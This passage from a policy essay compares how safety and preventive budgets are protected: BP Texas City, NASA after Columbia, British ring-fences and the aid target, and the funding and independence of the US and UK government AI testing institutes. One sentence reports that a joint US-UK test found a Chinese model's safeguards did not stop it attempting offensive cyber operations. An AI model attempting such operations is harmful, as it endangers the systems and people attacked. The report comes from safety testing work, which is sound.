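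After the merger, BP also broke up the group best placed to object, Amoco's central process-safety group, which had reported to a senior vice president. This saved money and moved most of the group's work to the business units. The Safety Review Panel concluded that BP's structure had left a number of "weak process safety voices" that could not influence strategic decisions. By 2004, the person arguing for Texas City's safety budget was the refinery's head, who also had to meet cost targets set by their own superiors.

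The Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA require companies to review the safety effects of budget cuts, mergers and staff changes before making them, as they already had to do for changes to equipment. Such a review would have forced BP to write down what a 25% cut would do, but it would not have provided any money, and BP's record suggests that managers can ignore the result. The refinery already reviewed some staffing changes under its own rules, and BP did not follow the advice those reviews gave about a second operator.

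### Debt, cash and injuries

Texas City is a single refinery with an unusually bad history. Evidence that financial pressure makes workplaces more dangerous in general comes mainly from the finance researchers Cohn and Wardlaw, who linked injuries to debt and falling cash flow. Their data come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey of workplace injuries and illnesses (Carrier Management, 2016).

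*The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety*, an early draft by Cohn and Wardlaw (2013), follows individual workplaces over time, so a foundry that is always more dangerous than an office does not distort the result. The link between debt and injuries held up in this comparison. Cohn and Wardlaw then looked at sudden changes in a company's cash that probably had nothing to do with safety. Injuries rose after losses and fell after windfalls, and the effect was stronger in companies with more debt.

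A link between debt and injuries is weak evidence that debt causes them, because a badly run company may both borrow too much and neglect its machines. Bad management is a harder way to explain why an unexpected gain in cash would reduce injuries. The method still depends on the shocks being unrelated to safety, which is a matter of judgement. The published paper adds that a company's value falls substantially as its injury rate rises, so shareholders may also lose when a company saves money on safety.

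Loans usually come with covenants, conditions such as a ceiling on the borrower's debt, and a company that breaks one gives its lenders the power to demand changes. This changes who controls the money, as BP's takeover of Texas City did. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety worsened for ordinary employees when creditors stepped in after a violation, and attributed this to pressure to cut costs.

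Safety can also suffer when business is good, and Texas City exploded after its most profitable year. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and safety violations at American metal mines increased substantially when world metal prices, which no single mine controls, rose. When ore is worth more, a mine loses more revenue for each hour it spends on safety instead of production. But when a shock gave mines extra cash without making production more valuable, injuries fell. A slump in demand can therefore harm safety by leaving less money for repairs, but it can also improve safety by easing the pressure to keep producing. Protecting a safety budget against bad years addresses only the shortage of money.

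All of these studies are limited because they mostly count ordinary injuries. At Texas City, the injury rate was low and improving while the risk of an explosion grew. The studies are good evidence that companies cut safety when money is tight, but they cannot show how much this raises the chance of a rare disaster.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing about a minute after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The Chemical Safety Board later modelled its Texas City inquiry on that investigation.

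The Columbia board found that the shuttle programme's safety staff depended largely on the programme for their funding. They could object to a risky decision, but the managers responsible for that decision also paid for their work. The board recommended a separate technical authority that would control the shuttle's engineering requirements and decide every request to waive one. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. This would stop a programme manager under pressure from weakening the checks by cutting the budget of the people doing them.

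NASA also set up its Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. The centre, based at Langley Research Center in Virginia, runs independent tests and analyses for NASA's riskier projects. It draws on engineers from across the agency, industry and universities. NASA pays for it from an agency-wide account called Safety, Security and Mission Services, so a project can ask for help without spending its own budget.

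This arrangement protects the centre from project managers but leaves it exposed to the White House and Congress, which set the budget for the agency-wide account that funds it every year. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget for the following fiscal year from $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion, or 24%, and that account from $3.1 billion to $2.1 billion, or 31%. The account's percentage cut would have been 1.3 times the agency's, but the account also pays for much of NASA's general administration, so this ratio does not show the centre's own share of the cut. In January 2026 Congress rejected most of the reduction and gave NASA about $24.4 billion.

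By then, nearly 4,000 NASA employees, about a fifth of its workforce, had applied to leave under the government's 2025 resignation offers. The centre borrows many of its experts from other parts of NASA, so these departures could weaken it even if its own budget was not cut.

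## British ring-fences and the legal target for aid

NASA took its safety centre's budget out of project managers' control, but Congress still sets that budget every year. British ministers have tried to limit their own freedom to cut spending by ring-fencing several budget lines and backing a foreign aid target set in an Act of Parliament. The austerity that began in 2010 tested the ring-fences, and the Covid pandemic tested the aid target ten years later.

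The Institute for Fiscal Studies (2015), a British research institute, calculated that spending by government departments fell 9.1% after inflation between the financial years 2010–11 and 2014–15. The government spared the National Health Service (NHS), schools and aid, while the Ministry of Justice and the main grant to local councils had each lost more than a third by 2015–16. Ministers also promised to protect scientific research and public health, which are not safety spending in the narrow sense but whose benefits, like those of safety spending, come late and are hard to see.

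### The science budget

In October 2010 George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, said that science would keep £4.6 billion a year until 2014–15. The department in charge could not spend the money on anything else. It also had to save £324 million within the science budget through efficiencies, but could put the savings back into research.

The government changed the meaning of "science budget" at the same time. The old budget covered the research councils, which fund research projects, and included their capital spending on buildings and equipment. The new one excluded all capital spending and added the UK Space Agency and the research money that universities received through a separate funding council. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group, calculated the government's planned spending under both definitions in *Public Funding of UK Science and Engineering* (2011).

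| Planned science budget, £ million in cash | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New definition | 4,575 | 4,576 | 4,577 | 4,577 | 4,576 | 0% |
| Old definition | 3,924 | 3,736 | 3,545 | 3,523 | 3,628 | −7.5% |

The previous government had planned to spend £4,124 million in 2010–11 under the old definition, and the fall from that figure was 12%. Most of the fall came from capital, which was now outside the ring-fence. In *Spending Review 2010* (2011), its evidence to MPs, the Campaign reported that research capital would fall by 46% over four years, compared with 43% for all capital spending in the department that held it. Some of this capital paid for routine maintenance, staff and small laboratory equipment, so the cut would affect much more than new buildings.

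Inflation reduced the real value of the ring-fenced part. The Treasury expected a loss of just under 10% over four years, according to BBC News' *Q&A* on the settlement, and the Campaign estimated 14.4%. Research costs may also rise faster than other prices. In the United States in 2010, the official price index for biomedical research rose 2.8%, while general prices rose 0.8%.

Inflation turned out to be lower than expected. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *CaSE 2015 Budget Briefing* (2015) treats a rise in total research funding from £5.5 billion to £5.9 billion over five years as keeping pace with prices, which implies inflation of 6 or 7% over the four years to 2014–15. At that rate the frozen budget lost about 6% of its value, a relative cut of between 0.6 and 0.7 when divided by the 9.1% cut for all departments. Under the old definition, the planned real cut was 13 or 14%,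 a relative cut of 1.4 or 1.5. Whether the plans protected science or cut it more than departments overall therefore depends on the definition used.

The capital cut did not last. Osborne announced new money for research facilities in one budget after another, and by the end of 2015–16 total capital spending since 2010 was only £41 million less than it would have been had it kept pace with inflation. The equivalent shortfall for the ring-fenced running-cost budget was £1 billion. The ring-fence had protected that budget from other claims, but it had also fixed a figure that ministers felt no need to raise, while new laboratories gave chancellors something to announce.

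Research isn't necessarily better off without a fence. Capital funding fell sharply in 2012–13, and nobody could know the money would come back. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, later found that officials had often picked projects at short notice to fit whatever money became available.

In 2015 the government promised to raise the ring-fenced budget with inflation. It paid for the increase largely with £1.5 billion of foreign aid, spread over five years, for research on the problems of developing countries. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Budget briefing 2016* (2016) puts the planned budget for 2019–20 at £5,094 million, including £518 million of aid. That leaves £4,576 million for all other research, the same as in 2011–12 before adjusting for inflation.

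When the Science and Technology Committee of the House of Commons asked the Business Secretary whether other costs had been moved into the ring-fence, he answered, correctly, that the ring-fence had been maintained in real terms. The increase from aid money did fund real research, some of it on tropical diseases. But the aid department already spent about £260 million a year on its own research, and if it cut that budget in response, money would only have moved from one department to another. The fenced budget also had to cover the running costs of new facilities. The National Audit Office put these at about £2 billion over five years for projects approved since 2007, which the Campaign estimated was 8% of the research bodies' running-cost budget.

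### The public health grant

In 2013 the government made councils in England responsible for public health and gave them a ring-fenced grant to pay for it. Their responsibilities included help to stop smoking, drug treatment, sexual health clinics and, from 2015, health visitors for young children. The ring-fence worked well for the first two years. The grant grew in 2013–14 and 2014–15, while councils' funding from central government was on course to fall 37% by 2015–16, according to a committee chair's statement on the UK Parliament website.

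Then, on 4 June 2015, two months into the financial year, the Chancellor announced £3 billion of savings across government, including £200 million from this grant. The ring-fence did not prevent this, because its rules bound the councils and not the Treasury. The Department of Health's *Local authority public health grant allocations 2015/16* (2015) describes a consultation that asked councils how to divide the cut, but not whether to make it. Of the 123 that replied, 54 wanted larger cuts for councils already receiving more than their share under the official formula, and 31 wanted the same percentage cut for every council. The department cut every council's grant by 6.2%, the option it had preferred from the start.

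The timing made it worse, because the department published the final decision in November, with five months of the year left. A council that had spent evenly and waited for the final figure would have had to cut its remaining spending by about 15%. Many councils had contracts they could not end quickly.

The Treasury chose to cut this grant because councils had not spent all of it. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils, replied that most of the underspending was planned. The fence let councils carry money forward, and the government had announced several years of funding at once so that they would build services up gradually. The surplus left by this planning led to the cut. The current rules carry the same risk. Councils may still keep unspent money in a public health reserve, but the government's circular for *Public health ring-fenced grant financial year 2026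 to 2027* (2026) warns that the department may reduce the grants of councils that repeatedly underspend.

Until October 2015 the NHS paid for the health visitors who see children under five, and the government had promised not to cut the NHS. Transferring these services and their £430 million to councils exposed them to cuts, as the King's Fund, a health policy charity, pointed out at the time. The government could then describe the savings as falling outside the NHS, although many councils paid between 40% and 80% of their public health money to NHS providers.

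The Health Foundation's *Investing in the public health grant* (2024) found that the grant was worth 28% less per person in 2024–25, after inflation, than the amount first allocated for 2015–16. A larger settlement narrowed the gap to 26% in 2025–26, according to the 2025 update. Sexual health services lost the most, an estimated 32%. Cuts per person tended to be larger in poorer areas, and Blackpool, the most deprived of them, lost £43 per person.

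For 2026–27 the grant is £4.4 billion, or just over £70 a person. It rose sharply that year, mostly because the government folded in separate grants for stopping smoking and treating addiction that councils were already receiving. The King's Fund's *Measuring a moving target* finds that without them the grant is flat, which would leave it about a quarter below its 2015–16 value per person. Even with them, it remains below its 2016–17 level in real terms. In a statement reproduced by the ADPH (2026), the association of councils' public health directors, the minister claims that the merged grant will be higher in real terms in every year of this Parliament than in 2024–25. Both accounts can be true because the minister is comparing with the grant's lowest point.

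The ring-fenced public health grant fell by a quarter over ten years in which the health department's spending on the NHS rose in real terms. Preventive spending without a ring-fence is a better comparison than the NHS budget. According to the King's Fund, councils' preventive spending on children's services fell from £4.2 billion in 2009–10 to less than £900 million in 2023–24, a drop of more than three-quarters, as the money went to children and adults already in urgent need. The periods and services differ, but councils under that kind of pressure would probably have taken far more from public health if the rules had let them.

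A council may pay part of its public health grant into a pooled fund that also supports other services, if it believes those services significantly affect public health and the arrangement is good value. Housing, parks and leisure centres could all qualify. Many such payments will be sensible, since damp homes make people ill, but the same rule leaves room for councils to use the grant to replace their own spending. MPs worried about this early on, and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee told officials they had missed an opportunity by not monitoring whether the new money was building up public health services or replacing existing spending. Since 2026 the government has responded by requiring councils to spend at least a set amount of the grant on stopping smoking (£152.8 million nationally) and on drug and alcohol services (£1.1 billion), and to report on both twice a year.

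### A legal duty to spend 0.7% on aid

The ring-fences were government decisions that a chancellor could revise in a single budget. For foreign aid, Parliament went further and put the spending target in law. The *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* required the responsible minister to ensure that aid reached 0.7% of gross national income, roughly the country's total income, in 2015 and every year after. Britain had first met this long-standing United Nations target in 2013.

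If the government misses the target, section 2 requires the minister to explain why in a statement to Parliament. The statement may refer to economic circumstances, the effect on taxes and borrowing, or events abroad, and must describe any steps taken to hit the target the following year. Under section 3, this statement is the only means of holding the government to its duty, and a failure to comply "does not affect the lawfulness of anything done".

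In *Breaching the 0.7% international aid target* (2025), Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, traces how Britain's legal target for aid came to have weak accountability clauses. All three main parties had promised the law in their 2010 manifestos, so few MPs examined it closely. A House of Commons committee spent five minutes on the two accountability clauses, though another committee had warned five years earlier that almost identical wording would give ministers "an easy excuse for not meeting the target". In the House of Lords, Lord Forsyth objected that the bill only required ministers to tell Parliament if they missed the target and give a reason. Supporters expected the embarrassment of doing so to make ministers meet it.

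Aid spending did very well for as long as the parties agreed on it. Their agreement protected it during the harshest years of austerity, when it rose while most departments were shrinking. The Act, which came into force after those years, in June 2015, recorded that agreement.

### From 0.7% to 0.3%

The pandemic first reduced aid through the target itself, because the target was a share of national income and income fell. *Management of the official development assistance spending target*, a report from the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, the official aid watchdog, describes how the aid department cut £2.5 billion during 2020 on the basis of forecasts that proved too pessimistic. The department later restored some of the money, and aid ended the year £1.43 billion, or 9%, below the original forecast. Britain still met the 0.7% target that year.

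In November 2020 the government announced that it would temporarily cut aid to 0.5% of national income in 2021. Ministers first said they would need to change the law, but by March they had decided that the emergency justified missing the target without a change. In July 2021 the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, said aid would return to 0.7% once the government was no longer borrowing for day-to-day spending and underlying debt was falling, both on a "sustainable basis". He warned that if the House of Commons rejected the plan, aid would return to 0.7% at once, probably with tax rises or cuts elsewhere. The Commons approved it by 333 votes to 298 in a motion with no legal force, and the former prime minister Theresa May was among the Conservatives who voted against it.

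Aid rose again to 0.58% of national income in 2023, but much of the increase was spent in Britain. International rules let governments count some of the cost of supporting refugees in their first year in the donor country as aid. The costs Britain reported rose from £628 million in 2020 to £4.3 billion in 2023, or 28% of all its aid, largely because the Home Office was housing asylum seekers in hotels. Since the government treated its aid target as a maximum as well as a minimum, this spending reduced the aid available for use abroad. Without refugee costs, aid in 2022 was 0.36% of national income. ICAI found that easy access to the aid budget had weakened the Home Office's incentive to find cheaper housing. Sweden limits such costs to 8% of its aid budget, but the British government rejected ICAI's suggestion to consider a cap.

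In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that aid would fall again, to 0.3% of national income by 2027, to pay for defence. The Treasury put the saving at £6.5 billion, the same as the planned increase in the defence budget. This was a political shock rather than a revenue shock. The minister for development called 0.3% the "new normal". *UK aid spending to 2029*, published in 2026 by the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, puts the fall at 42%, from £15.3 billion in 2023 to a planned £8.8 billion in 2027–28. The commission found no sign of planning for a return to 0.7%, although that is still the official aim. The government no longer guarantees even 0.3%.

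Britain's first cuts, in 2020, fell most heavily on the aid it gave directly to particular countries. Much of its money for bodies such as the World Bank was safer because Britain had signed agreements lasting several years. At least in the short term, these promises to outside parties that were counting on the money held up better than a duty the government owed to Parliament.

### Why no court enforced the target

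Section 3 is an ouster clause, a provision meant to keep the courts from reviewing a government decision. Whether it covers a deliberate, long-term breach is a serious legal question. The government argues that the Act allows for missed targets and that Parliament approved the conditions for returning to 0.7%. Lord Garnier, a former government law officer, argued that ministers may fall short of the target but "cannot deliberately aim off". Section 2 gives his argument some support, because a minister who must describe steps towards meeting the target next year is presumably meant to be trying to meet it.

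The International Planned Parenthood Federation, a charity that had lost its British funding, brought the question to the High Court in 2021. The judge refused to let the case go ahead. *Judge denies legal challenge against FCDO over UK aid cuts* (Worley, 2021) reported that, according to the charity, the judge's reasons were that it had applied too late and that the government was entitled to cancel contracts. According to ICAI, the court also considered that the government had acted within the scope of the Act.

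The 2025 cut was a better test, since nobody could call it a response to an emergency. The ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group, wrote to the government in May 2025 to argue that ministers had in effect changed the target without changing the law. But the challengers gave up before a full hearing. According to *Ministers are hiding behind a legal loophole* (2025), by Bond, the network of British aid charities, lawyers thought the case itself was strong but saw a 50% risk that the court would refuse to hear it because of the ouster clause. That risk made the case too expensive for a charity to pursue.

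The Act therefore imposed a duty that nobody could enforce, and the government could ignore that duty without repealing the Act. It had some effect in 2021, when ministers faced a difficult vote and a rebellion in their own party. When the second cut came in 2025, Fox saw no sign that ministers would hold a vote.

### The case against ring-fencing

Many economists dislike ring-fences, even effective ones, because they force deeper cuts on everything else. In *Forget horse-trading over cuts* (2015), Ryan Bourne of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, pointed out that total public spending had fallen by only 2.9% in real terms between 2010–11 and 2014–15, while spending had fallen by 22.3% on housing and community amenities, 15.4% on public order and safety, and 11% on transport. Bourne blamed the uneven cuts on the government's decision to protect health, schools, pensions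 and aid. He wanted ministers to review every programme on its merits, with no ring-fences and no targets set as a percentage of national income.

His objection is stronger when the ring-fence is large. If a government has to cut its budget by 10% and spares half of it, the other half must be cut by 20%. If it spares 1%, the rest must be cut by 10.1%. The objection is therefore weak against protecting a single small programme, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, unless dozens of other small programmes get the same protection.

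His complaint that ring-fences protect the wrong things is harder to answer. The big British ring-fences protected services that many voters use now and pushed the cuts towards councils, which do much of the country's preventive work. Yet the Health Foundation reports that an extra year of healthy life costs about £3,800 through councils' public health services and £13,500 through the NHS. A parliamentary inquiry, the Health Committee's *Cuts to public health risks widening health inequalities* (2016), called the public health cuts a false economy. Ring-fencing the NHS but not the public health grant was probably a poor use of protection, even if it was popular.

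Protecting a fixed amount can also waste money. ICAI found that while British aid was growing towards 0.7% and then holding there, departments bid for shares of it that they often lacked the staff and systems to spend well. A safety programme could have the same problem if its ring-fence guaranteed more money than its competent staff could use.

Bourne wrote that if ministers still wanted to protect some spending, they should do it properly and adjust for changes in prices and demand. The science and public health ring-fences did not meet that standard, since neither rose automatically with inflation. The Health Foundation calculated that restoring the public health grant to its 2015–16 value per person would have required another £1 billion in 2025–26, on top of a grant of £3.9 billion.

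## Government AI testing institutes in the United States and Britain

Ring-fencing money for a small safety programme costs little, but neither the United States nor Britain has done so for its AI testing institute. Both governments set up their institutes in late 2023 to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Companies take part voluntarily, and neither institute can order a company to change or withhold a model. Both institutes depend on the ordinary government budget, whereas some other agencies collect fees from the firms they oversee.

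### An institute without a statute

President Joe Biden's administration set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's measurement standards. No act of Congress created the institute, so a later administration could rename it, redirect it or close it without repealing any law.

Congress still gave NIST up to $10 million to start the institute in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, while cutting NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Two members of Congress, one from each party, had asked for another $10 million but did not get it.

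Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, but that did not abolish the institute. A month later, news outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, targeting those still on probation, which usually lasts a year. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that this could be fatal to the institute because it was so new that most of its staff were on probation. A uniform rule would have hit the newest office hardest, much as BP's uniform cost target hit its oldest plants hardest. The institute's $10 million appropriation would not have helped, because it paid for staff but did not stop the administration from dismissing them.

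The institute survived, and later in 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its basic funding stayed at $10 million in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The funding held steady partly because Congress funded fiscal 2025 through a full-year continuing resolution, a law that mostly carries forward the previous year's amounts, so the centre's supporters did not have to make a new case for it that year.

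The wording for fiscal 2026 protected the centre less than the steady figure suggests. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanied the law, in which Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement but "up to" $10 million of it through CAISI. NIST could apparently have given the centre $6 million and still complied, as long as it spent the rest of the $55 million on other AI work. Congress also barred agencies from cutting any listed programme without its committees' approval, but that rule does little to protect the centre when the listed amount is only a ceiling.

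A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal technology, brought the centre's total funding for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer is an AI news site funded mainly by the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving. The loan covers only two years.

### Why an authorization is not an appropriation

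In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced a bill to write the centre into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST and would authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously a week later.

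Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. An authorization is a law that creates the programme or defines its work, and it often sets how much Congress may later provide. Only the yearly appropriation lets the agency draw money from the Treasury. The $20 million in Obernolte's bill is "to be authorized to be appropriated", whereas the sums in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft funding bill for fiscal 2027, "are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury".

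Obernolte's bill would not itself fund the centre if it became law. Congress would still decide each year whether to provide $20 million, $10 million or nothing. Congress can also fund the centre without a law establishing it, as it has for three years.

| Amount | Where it comes from | Does it supply money? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Yes |
| $27 million | White House budget request for fiscal 2027 | No, Congress would have to agree |
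| $20 million a year | Obernolte's bill, approved in committee | No, it is an authorization |
| $100 million a year | Amendment to Obernolte's bill, withdrawn | No |

Obernolte thought his own figure was too low. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. Transformer's sources said the increase was stopped because of a House rule that keeps such bills within a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million. Obernolte had also helped to draft a much broader AI bill that would authorize $300 million over three years, but it would override many state AI laws, and opposition to that had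 left it with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

The smaller bill would still give the centre a statutory mandate, so a Commerce Secretary could not close it without a new law, and researchers might be more willing to join an office with a secure future. But the section expires five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre would lose its legal basis in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money. The bill lapses if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

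### The fiscal 2027 budget

In April 2026 the White House asked Congress to raise the AI centre's budget to $27 million while cutting NIST as a whole by 53.8%, from $1,847 million to $854 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, gives these figures. About two-thirds of the fall would come from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added for fiscal 2026. Without those projects, the cut to NIST would be 28%. The AI centre would be one of the few parts of NIST to grow, and the request included 34 new posts for AI work.

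Congress has not settled NIST's funding for fiscal 2027. The House appropriations committee's bill provides $725 million for NIST's research programmes outside local projects, $119 million (14%) less than in fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. That is close to what the White House requested. The Senate's draft, released in mid-November, keeps most civilian research accounts near their 2026 levels.

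NIST began fiscal 2027 on 1 October without a new funding law and has been running on a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December. Agencies under a continuing resolution normally keep spending at the previous year's rate, which for the centre means about $10 million a year and no money for the 34 new posts. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published on 19 November, described the amounts and the protective conditions as unsettled. Congress can pass the full bills, extend the resolution or let funding lapse, in which case most of NIST's staff would probably have to stop work. A lapse is a real risk, because Congress passed the fiscal 2026 bill only in January 2026, after a record-breaking government shutdown.

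The centre's appropriation has not risen since 2024, although nobody in this negotiation openly opposes the centre. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at the July hearing that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", and Obernolte replied that it would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. OpenAI has also asked for more support for the centre. A budget that needs the agreement of both chambers grows slowly, and when an agency's work is expanding, slow growth can do as much harm as a cut.

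### Control without a budget cut

The White House made major changes to the centre in 2026 without cutting its funding. In April it removed the new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In an executive order signed on 2 June, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing what advanced models can do in cyberattacks.

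A week later, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the order took effect, though the centre was to keep testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the report. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI's next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director.

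Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepted in a letter to the White House that the NSA's expertise was essential, but asked officials to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that open results help other researchers and steer businesses away from insecure Chinese models. Publication also matters for the budget, because test results are among the few things the centre can show the people who decide its funding. In April, the White House had itself requested $5 million for work that included publishing evaluations of the most advanced models.

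Despite the halt, the centre and its British counterpart published a joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited the assessment in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He also complained that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan had included that work.

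By the autumn the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed the plan on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help run the centre.

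ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press article from 8 November, described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said the White House connection was informal. The centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Both accounts depend on anonymous sources, and it is unclear from them how many people have moved. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, though it had not brought a larger appropriation by early December.

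The centre kept its $10 million appropriation for 2026, so its relative cut was zero. But if its staff can test a model and cannot tell anyone outside government what they found, the public gets much less for the same money, and a table of appropriations would not show that loss.

### Britain's multi-year settlement

Britain started with far more money. In 2023 the government gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute, then renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped its work on bias and disinformation. Like the American centre, it has no statute of its own. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and ministers could close or merge it administratively.

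The British institute differs from the American one mainly in how far ahead its managers can plan. In June 2025 the Treasury's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) later published the yearly amounts.

| £ million | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
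| AI Security Institute | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The institute's flat budget of £60 million a year is 9% lower than its 2025–26 budget. If prices rise by 2% a year, it will buy about 16% less in 2029–30 than the 2025–26 budget did. The department's overall research budget is meant to grow faster than inflation over the same period, so on these plans ministers protected the institute less than the average programme. DSIT describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations", which is a modest aim when the models the institute tests are improving quickly.

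The £240 million isn't binding either. DSIT warns that its figures are only a guide, because it may move money away from programmes that underspend or do not deliver. An institute that hires more slowly than planned could lose funding, as English councils lost part of their public health grant.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research and is part of the same DSIT plan, has firmer legal protection. The 2022 Act that created it prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. Its budget is due to rise from £184 million to £400 million by 2029–30, but the Act does not guarantee that money, so the increase reflects ministers' support for the agency.

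The British institute also pays for research outside government. In March 2025 the UK government announced a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on AI security, including how to prevent misuse and failures in critical systems. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Companies and charities contribute part of that money. Even counted in full, the two funds total less than a third of the institute's budget for one year, and they are spread over several years. The government can easily end such grants between rounds, but once it has signed an agreement, the researcher has a claim on the money. Britain's aid cuts in 2020 likewise fell less heavily on bodies with signed multi-year agreements.

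The Associated Press put the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer, which also counted the loan, wrote that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. It also noted that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. This suggests that the British testers found more, but the American testers may have passed on findings that the companies did not publish.

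### Budget design and political will

Budget design explains the difference in planning and part of the difference in size. A British manager can offer a researcher a three-year contract with some confidence, while an American manager in early December knows the budget less than a week ahead. British ministers could decide on their own to put £100 million into a new taskforce, but an American president has to wait for Congress to raise the centre's budget to $27 million.

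The same American design protects better against a hostile executive. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave NIST's research account $492 million more than the White House had requested, though most of the difference went to local projects. In Britain the government usually controls the House of Commons, so the ministers who promised £240 million could withdraw it with little resistance, as their predecessors and colleagues did with foreign aid.

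Political will explains most of the American centre's loss of independence. Neither institute has a legal duty to publish or a director with a fixed term, and a British minister could silence the AI Security Institute as quickly as the White House silenced CAISI. The British institute is also close to government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. So far ministers have used that closeness to give the institute influence over policy, and they have let it publish.

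Obernolte's bill would not have prevented the events of 2026. It would let the Commerce Secretary choose a director with no fixed term, and it would let the director decide what to publish. Adding a fixed term and a duty to publish, with an exception for dangerous details, would have cost almost nothing. A determined White House might still have ignored these requirements, as British ministers ignored the aid target, but it would have had to do so openly and explain itself to Congress.

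## Trust funds a legislature controls: Superfund and the US prevention fund

The American AI centre needs a new appropriation from Congress every year. Congress has tried to give two other kinds of preventive work steadier funding, but it has since weakened the protection of both. Superfund, created in 1980 to clean up toxic waste sites, has a trust fund that Congress meant to fill with taxes on oil and chemicals. The Prevention and Public Health Fund, created in 2010, is a permanent appropriation for work such as vaccination and helping people stop smoking.

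### How a federal trust fund works

A US federal trust fund is an account at the Treasury. Before it can pay for anything, it needs income, usually from a tax whose proceeds the law credits to the account. A law must also set the fund's purpose, and an agency must have permission to spend the money, which normally comes from Congress's yearly appropriation. Congress can change any of these by passing an ordinary law.

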